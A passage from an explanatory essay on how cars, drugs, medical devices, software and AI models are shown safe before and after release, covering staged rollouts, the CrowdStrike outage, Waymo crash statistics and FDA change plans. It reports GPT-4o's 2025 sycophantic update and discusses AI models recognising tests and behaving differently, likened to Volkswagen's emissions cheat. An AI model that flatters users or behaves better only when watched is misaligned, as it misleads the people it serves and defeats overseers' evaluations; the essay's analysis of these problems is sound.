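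In 2023 the FDA proposed that makers avoid predicates with known safety problems or design-related recalls. The EU's rules make long chains harder to build for implants and other high-risk devices, because a maker that claims equivalence to another company's product needs a contract giving it access to that product's technical file. AI makers could also run the new program and the original on the same scans, a test that is impossible with hip implants. In the example above, reviewers who saw the results would notice that the sixth program finds ten fewer bleeds in every hundred than the first.

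## How do software and AI companies decide that a release is ready?

Software companies also compare each new version with the one before it, but they do much of this testing on their own customers. An ordinary program doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. The company decides in small steps, and it can still reverse its decision at most of them.

### From a change to a release

Suppose an engineer rewrites the part of the photo app that removes duplicate pictures. When she submits the change, a server builds the app and runs thousands of automated tests within minutes. One test might load two copies of a picture and check that exactly one is left. If a test fails, the server rejects the change.

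She also puts the new code behind a feature switch, a setting on the company's servers that turns a function on or off without a new release. The code can then sit unused on every phone until the company turns it on. In a staged rollout, the company might turn it on for 1% of users and wait a day. If crashes and complaints stay at their usual level, the company goes on to 10%, 50% and then everyone. Engineers call the check on the first small group canary testing, after the birds that coal miners carried to detect gas.

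A release that rarely crashes may still leave users no better off. To check whether it helps them, companies run a randomised comparison, or A/B test. A computer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, as in a drug trial, and the company compares the groups on a measure such as how many pictures people share. A company can enrol a million app users in a day at almost no cost, so it can detect much smaller differences than most drug trials can. The users rarely know they are taking part. A large sample doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as Pfizer found when it relied on cholesterol.

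Many companies set their own tolerable level of failure in advance, which engineers call an error budget. If the photo app is supposed to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If a bad release takes it down for 40 minutes, the team stops adding features and works on reliability until the month ends. This works when failures are minor and similar, but not when they differ as much as a minute of slow-loading pictures and a minute in which a pump delivers an overdose.

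If a stage goes badly, the company rolls back, which means restoring the previous version. With a feature switch this can take seconds.

### A fault that strikes one user in 100,000

Suppose the new code destroys the whole photo collection of one user in 100,000, at random. If n users have the update, the chance that none of them has lost any photos is 0.99999^n.

| Users with the update | Chance of at least one loss | Expected losses |
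|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 70,000 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | Practically certain | 1,000 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company must expose about 300,000 people to the release, and it should expect three of them to lose their pictures. A full release to 100 million users would have affected about 1,000 people, so stopping at this stage spares about 997 of them. That is a very good result if the three have backups. If the product were an infusion pump and the fault were fatal, an average of three patients would have died. A staged rollout cannot prevent all harm when the company learns of the fault only because it harms someone.

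A single case may also go unnoticed. Suppose one user in 10,000 also loses their collection for other reasons. Among 300,000 users that makes about 30 losses, give or take five or six, so three more from the update would look like ordinary variation. The company would need about nine million users before the extra losses stood out clearly, and by then the update would have destroyed about 90 collections.

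### Why companies release quickly

A company that ships once a year might put 250 changes into one release. If the program crashes, the cause could be any one of those changes, or interference between any of the 31,125 pairs of them. A weekly release with five changes has only ten pairs, and the engineers still remember what they wrote.

Real use also turns up problems that tests miss. No laboratory covers every phone model, language and odd habit that customers have. A company that waits a year to release still finds these problems, but all at once and with all its customers exposed to them. During that year, its customers keep using the old version, which has faults of its own.

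Security strengthens the argument for speed. Once a company publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the hole, so customers who put off installing it become easier targets. AI has left companies less time. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a software company's engineers and the people attacking it can both use the model. Holding every security repair for a six-month review would often do more harm than the faults it caught would have done.

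For years, surveys by DORA, a research programme at Google, suggested that releasing quickly need not make software less reliable, because teams that released often also tended to have fewer failed releases. AI has complicated that finding. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the link between AI use and the speed of delivery changed from negative to positive within a year. Heavier AI use was still associated with more instability, meaning releases that fail or need urgent repair.

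Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. The survey can't show that AI caused the failures, since teams that were already struggling may have adopted it to catch up. But we would expect failures to rise if AI writes code faster than people can review and test it.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI reports similar results, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The post lists a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code), a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and an increase from 5% to 6% in the share of changes that fail. These numbers are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, teams must have made fewer than half as many changes, yet the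 post also describes them as completing more work. The figures may come from different groups of companies, so they are better evidence that instability rose than of the size of the rise.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system so that it can stop attacks early. If it fails there, the whole computer crashes. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification tests, but the small data files it uses to recognize new attacks go out much faster.

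In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this feature listed 21 fields to examine, but the program supplied values for only 20. The company ran manual tests, 12 automated tests and a stress test, but none exposed the mismatch. In the test data, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look at the missing value. The first several data files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there.

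On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that specified a real value for the 21st field. The tool that checked such files passed it because the tool was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than eight million Windows systems went into a loop of restarting and crashing. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't finish starting couldn't reliably download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to come back online.

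Better tests could have caught the fault. Level A aircraft software needs tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and a similar rule here would have required a test with a real value in the 21st field. A staged rollout would also have limited the damage, because the file crashed nearly every computer that received it, and this would have been obvious among the first thousand. CrowdStrike had not been staging these files. It has since added canary testing, followed by release to successively larger groups with a wait after each, and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. Customers can now choose when and where to install the files.

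The fast channel was justified because new attacks can occur before a certification test is finished. But an hour's trial on a few thousand machines would have delayed protection only slightly.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

CrowdStrike's failure was easier to recognise than one in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

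OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. This limits the argument for small changes, because a company can test each one and still miss their combined effect.

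Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, whose results generally looked good, and safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious people. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

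When the numbers conflicted with the testers' unease, managers went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later described as wrong. The A/B test was especially weak evidence because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had used in training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on those ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, far faster than any drug or car recall. However, restoring the old model could not undo decisions people had already made on the new one's advice, and some of the resulting harms might take months to show up.

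OpenAI said it would now treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Leading AI developers now do more than this before releasing a major model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are safety frameworks, in which a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to safeguards for models that have them. When the company releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model and its test results.

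Some AI abilities are dangerous only if the wrong people use them. For example, a model that can find holes in a hospital's network is useful to both the hospital and its attackers. Anthropic dealt with this by releasing one model under two names on 9 November 2026, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Similarly, anyone can buy aspirin, but stronger painkillers need a prescription.

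Safeguards that stop dangerous requests also stop harmless ones. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June, it had a weaker model answer questions on some risky topics. The company said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose they trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million sessions, they would trigger in 40,000, of which at most 100 would be dangerous. A company under pressure to please its customers will want to loosen such safeguards, and needs evidence that it can do so safely.

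### Who judges the evidence?

For version 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next threshold is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not do this. It also raised its rating of the risk that the model's own behaviour would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

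The argument behind such ratings resembles a safety case. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes claims, backs them with supporting claims, and lists its own limitations. It claims that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that if such misalignment has gone unnoticed, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. An aircraft maker could not use phrases like these in place of a probability such as one in a billion, though nobody yet knows how to calculate a credible number for a model.

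In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews most major system cards, describes the judgements this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks the resulting decisions are usually good, but he wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed the next biological threshold. In one exercise, specialists used Mythos 5.2 to produce results that graders estimated would have taken them 15 working days to reproduce without it. The estimate for work done with another recent Claude model was 8.4 days. Without a limit written down beforehand, the company can always decide that the latest increase was not quite enough. Drug trial researchers choose their endpoint in advance for the same reason.

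Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states linked a recognition of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a language model's test results can become less reliable in this way even if nobody intended it.

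Outside testers can challenge a company's judgement if the company gives them access. METR, an independent evaluator, tested version 5.1, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. The news article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time with this version. The system card for version 5.2, two months later, again included tests by the institute. A carmaker in Europe can't choose to leave its technical service out of testing before release.

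California and the European Union require the largest developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither approves a model before release. The US government has restricted one after release. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, because it feared that attackers could get round the safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

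An executive order from the same month lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the details in August but did not publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems fair, since a developer that has seen the government shut off a rival's model has a strong reason to volunteer. But because the criteria are unpublished, outsiders can't check whether an AI developer meets them, whereas drug companies can read what the FDA requires.

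The table compares the usual arrangements for each kind of product.

| Product | Who must prove it | What | When | To whom | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | The maker | The car meets federal standards | Before sale | Nobody in advance; NHTSA may check later | The maker; NHTSA can require a recall after sale |
| Cars in Europe | The maker | A representative car and the factory meet the rules | Before sale | An approval authority | The approval authority |
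| New drugs | The company | Benefits outweigh risks, based on trials in people | Before sale | The FDA or a European authority | The regulator |
| Medical devices | The maker | Safety and performance, or equivalence to an existing device, depending on risk and country | Before sale | The FDA or a notified body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices | The FDA or the notified body |
| Ordinary software | Usually nobody | The company sets its own tests and measures | Before, during and after rollout | The company's own managers | The company |
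| Leading AI models | The developer, largely under its own policy | Dangerous abilities are below set thresholds, or the safeguards are adequate | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Its own managers; outside testers and the US government by agreement | The developer; the US government suspended access to one model after launch |

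## How much testing would show that a product is safe?

The photo app's maker had to give an update to about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 100,000. Testers of dangerous products use the same arithmetic in reverse to work out how high a product's failure rate could still be after many runs without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

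(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. "95% confident" means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, a clean run this long would happen at most one time in 20.

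If 3,000 patients take a new drug in its final trials and none has liver failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could still have liver failure. If instead half of the 3,000 patients took a placebo, the limit would be 1 in 500, because only 1,500 took the drug.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the American death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance needed for 95% confidence, about 275 million miles without a death. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that they are slightly safer than human drivers would take even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower,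 they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement with the same confidence.

An aircraft maker would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that the rate is below one in a billion hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340,000 years to fly that long.

### Why faster testing doesn't solve the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined several ways to shorten testing. One is to run many copies of a program at once. If the limit is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies of a program that just meets it would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

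Running tests faster than real time is possible only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day could be tested in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time.

Butler and Finelli also looked at models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as engineers remove bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Makers also couldn't rely on several separately written programs that vote on each answer, because no practical test could show that the programs fail independently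 at such low rates.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also found that often no one can demonstrate the required reliability, even if the software achieves it. With no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000.

Standards writers have accepted part of this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation regulators instead rely on control of the development process, as described earlier.

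### 271 million miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before release. Waymo has now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles they calculated, but it did so by carrying passengers. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and its fleet has since grown much faster than he assumed.

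Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from the same kind of Poisson calculation that Waymo uses, and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

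| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

A confidence interval shows how much the result might be due to luck. Three serious crashes could easily have been one or seven, so the last interval is the widest. None of the intervals accounts for mistakes in the human benchmark.

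Waymo's researchers build that benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figures because, by a national estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo must report every injury crash, but the national estimate may not fit each city.

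The benchmark represents average driving, so a car could beat it and still fall short of the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Research led by the insurer Swiss Re together with Waymo gives a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

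### What outsiders found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Even tiny scrapes involving automated cars had to be reported, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than that of human drivers in the same areas.

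Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead far less often than human drivers did. Other drivers may also have run into Waymo's cars less often, but the uncertainty interval included no difference. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was about the same as for human drivers, but that estimate was based on very few miles.

Part of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats. About half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes had nobody inside, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person who can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes above a certain severity and found injuries in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, which accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that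 airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty seats probably don't explain most of the reduction.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators publish little or none. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate crash rates for the other operators, and warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

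### Deaths

Human drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would average about three over the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet exactly as dangerous would still have one death or none about 20% of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, but most crashes in it are not fatal, so the 95% reduction is mainly evidence about injuries.

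Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the automated cars they studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet with that rate would drive 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time by luck alone.

Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them. That car bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Waymo's software did nothing to cause the death, but the figures for human drivers include people who were hit through no fault of their own, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes on both sides. The rule of three applies only when there are no deaths, so counting this one raises Kalra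 and Paddock's threshold from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

The same crash was one of only three behind researchers' claim in July 2026 that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hailing and other for-hire cars. Even with correct data, three crashes would have been compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate. An editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) says the researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is worthwhile, but Waymo points out that no public data cover those drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail.

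### How a clean record loses value

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, test conditions match real use, and the product stays the same.

If engineers drive 30 routes 100 times each, they make 3,000 trips, but if the car nearly always does the same thing on the same route, they learn little more than they would from 30. The upper limit they can put on the failure rate is then closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000. A fleet of identical cars has the same problem, because one unusual event, such as a citywide power cut, can expose a fault in all of them on the same day.

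Tests have to cover the same conditions as real use, in the same proportions. Suppose a robotaxi completes 300,000 trips without a crash, all in dry weather. Its makers can put the crash rate for dry trips below 1 in 100,000, but they have no statistical evidence about snow. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only adults doesn't show what dose is safe for a child, and Waymo's figures exclude freeways, so they aren't evidence about safety there.

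The question of how much testing is enough comes up again in each new city. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a serious-injury crash, which its data page lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The evidence on less severe crashes is stronger, since Waymo had about two airbag crashes in Atlanta, compared with 24 expected at the human rate. A cautious company can therefore start with a small fleet in a new city and use the more common, less severe crashes as an early check.

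A strict tester would restart the mile count after every software update. Waymo instead combines all its releases, arguing that safety researchers often do this and that splitting the data makes the results less certain. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and the fleet was adding about 17 million a month. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, of which only three or four would cause serious injuries. A month of driving is therefore enough to tell whether a release has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but far too little for any conclusion about deaths.

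Combining results from different releases can also hide a bad one. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's injury crashes for a month, from about 11 to 23. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Companies that frequently update their products therefore need to track each release separately, even though the results will be less certain.

### Getting more from less testing

Engineers can use simulation to concentrate on rare dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 10,000 miles. If the software handles 30,000 varied simulations of that event without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 collision in 10,000 such events. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit of one such collision in 100 million miles. Showing the same thing by driving would take 300 million miles.

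This works only if pedestrians step out about as often as the engineers think, the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and the simulated car brakes like the real car. It also covers only the dangers engineers thought to simulate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. That is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat those drivers' mistakes, but crashes caused by people can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

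Evidence from an earlier version can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the old version of a program failed once in a million uses. Reviewers think there is a 90% chance that the new version is just as reliable, and a 10% chance that a change has made it fail once in 10,000 uses. A bad version would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 uses without a failure, while a good one would have a 97% chance. If the new version does get through them, the reviewers should put the chance that it is bad at about 0.6%. If they had started with a 50% chance, they would end at about 5%. The result depends on their starting judgement and on the assumption that they have considered every way the new version could be bad.

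Near misses and minor crashes happen much more often than serious ones, so testers can count them sooner. Using them to forecast serious crashes means assuming a steady ratio between the two, and Waymo's own data show how far that ratio can shift. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. With another product, the forecast could instead be too optimistic, as when Pfizer's drug improved cholesterol but increased deaths. Near-miss counts are better used as a warning than as proof of safety, because an unexpected rise deserves investigation even if nobody knows how many injuries it predicts.

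### Products that recognise a test

None of these methods works if the product behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On the road, they turned down their pollution controls and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Repeating the official test would have made regulators more confident but given them no information about emissions in ordinary driving.

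An AI model can also detect signs of a test, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist. If a newer model does less harm in a test than its predecessor, but its output more often mentions being tested, the lower rate of harm alone doesn't show whether the model is safer or only better at detecting tests. The output may also be wrong about being in a test, or the model may behave the same way regardless.

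Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything harmful. If testers could treat all of them as ordinary use, they could put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful actions. If the model recognises half of the tests and might behave better in those, only 1,500 count, and the limit is 1 in 500. If it recognises 99%, only 30 count, and the limit is 1 in 10. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. Any proposal to certify AI models statistically has to deal with this problem.

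Testers can make their tasks more realistic, or change the clues that suggest a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also check behaviour in actual use, as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen did. For an AI model, that means comparing how often it acts harmfully in customers' tasks with how often it does so in similar tests. The developer usually holds the records of customers' use, so an outside evaluator can make the comparison only if the developer provides access.

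## What happens when an approved product changes or fails?

A regulator approves a product based on evidence about one version of it. Engineers can reuse that evidence for a later version only if they know what the change affects. When a carmaker replaces a steel bracket with a thicker one, engineers can usually work this out. It is harder with software, because a small edit can alter how a distant part of the program behaves. It is harder still with a retrained AI model, because training can change millions of internal values at once, and nobody can tell by reading those values which cases the model will now get wrong.

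Reviewing every change would cause its own harm. The 510(k) applications described earlier took 139 days on average. A company that improved its program for detecting brain bleeds every month would have four more versions ready before the FDA decided on the first, and patients would still be getting the original version. But if the company could change anything without review, the FDA's original review would soon be a poor guide to the program hospitals were using.

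### When a changed device needs a new review

In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) route must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change qualifies and keeps a record of its reasons. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives makers four questions to work through:

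1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the maker probably doesn't need to apply.
2. Does it only restore the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? Again, probably not. If a pump should deliver 10 milligrams an hour but delivers 12, the maker can correct the error.
3. Does it create or alter a danger of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it involve a new safeguard needed to prevent such harm? If so, the maker probably has to apply.
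4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? Again, the maker probably has to apply.

Changes that make a product safer can also need review. A new software limit that stops nurses from programming an overdose into a pump would probably need one under the third question, so patients may wait months for it. If the maker's analysis shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must apply for review even if every test went well.

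The maker has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not just with the version before it. If each of five updates to the bleed detector missed one more bleed in every 100 than the version before, the fifth comparison would show five more missed bleeds in every 100. This limits the kind of drift that can build up along a chain of predicates, but only within one maker's product.

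### Changes approved in advance

Retraining an AI program will often require a new application under the fourth question. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the current version (2025) keeps them.

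The first part describes the changes and how the device should perform afterwards. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) explains that makers should limit the number of changes and specify when each will happen, how widely it will apply, and whether people or software will carry it out. The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against limits fixed in advance and delivering the update. The test data must not have been used in training and should generally come from different hospitals. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

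An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law existed. The software guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and almost 99% of the scans were good enough to judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes that sets out the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis. The maker therefore has to set the standard before it knows how a retrained version will perform.

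A pass mark is unreliable if the test set is too small. Suppose the plan for the bleed detector lets the company release any retrained version that finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a test set. A version whose true detection rate is only 93% would still pass about 29% of the time if the set contained 100 bleeds, but only about 4% of the time if it contained 500. The FDA's only chance to notice that the test set is too small is when it reviews the plan.

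The law also requires rivals who want to use the device as a predicate to compare their product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan, so they can't claim equivalence to a version the FDA never reviewed. A plan helps less when someone other than the device maker makes the change, such as the supplier of an AI model that the device maker builds on.

### Auditing the carmaker's updates

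UN Regulation 156 requires a different check, of how a carmaker manages its software updates. All new cars in the European Union have had to comply since July 2024. An approval authority or its technical service audits the maker's software update management system. The maker must show, among other things, that it can identify the software in each car, work out which other systems an update might affect, and select only the cars that the update fits. A maker that passes receives a certificate that lasts at most three years.

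The authority then checks how a representative car handles updates sent over the air. If an installation fails, the car must be able to go back to the previous version or enter a safe state. It must have enough power to finish installing the update, and nobody should be able to drive it during an installation that would make driving unsafe. The maker also has to tell the owner what the update is for.

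After that, the maker itself decides whether each update affects anything the authority approved. Suppose the maker of the hatchback writes one update that redraws the map screen and another that changes how hard the car brakes in an emergency. It can send out the map update after recording why it affects no approved system. The braking update changes something the authority approved, so the maker must go back to the authority before sending it out.

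Letting the maker decide which updates need review saves the authority from reviewing thousands of trivial ones, but the maker can misjudge an update. For example, a new map screen might send so much data over the car's shared network that a wheel-speed reading reaches the antilock brakes late. An auditor can check that the maker looks for such connections, but probably won't find this one. In the United States, carmakers need no permission to send an update, although they must not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires.

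### Making the applicant show that old evidence still holds

Aircraft engineers check software with other software, such as a tool that measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. If the tool overlooks gaps, engineers may certify a program they never fully tested. Under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, the applicant must therefore qualify such a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job.

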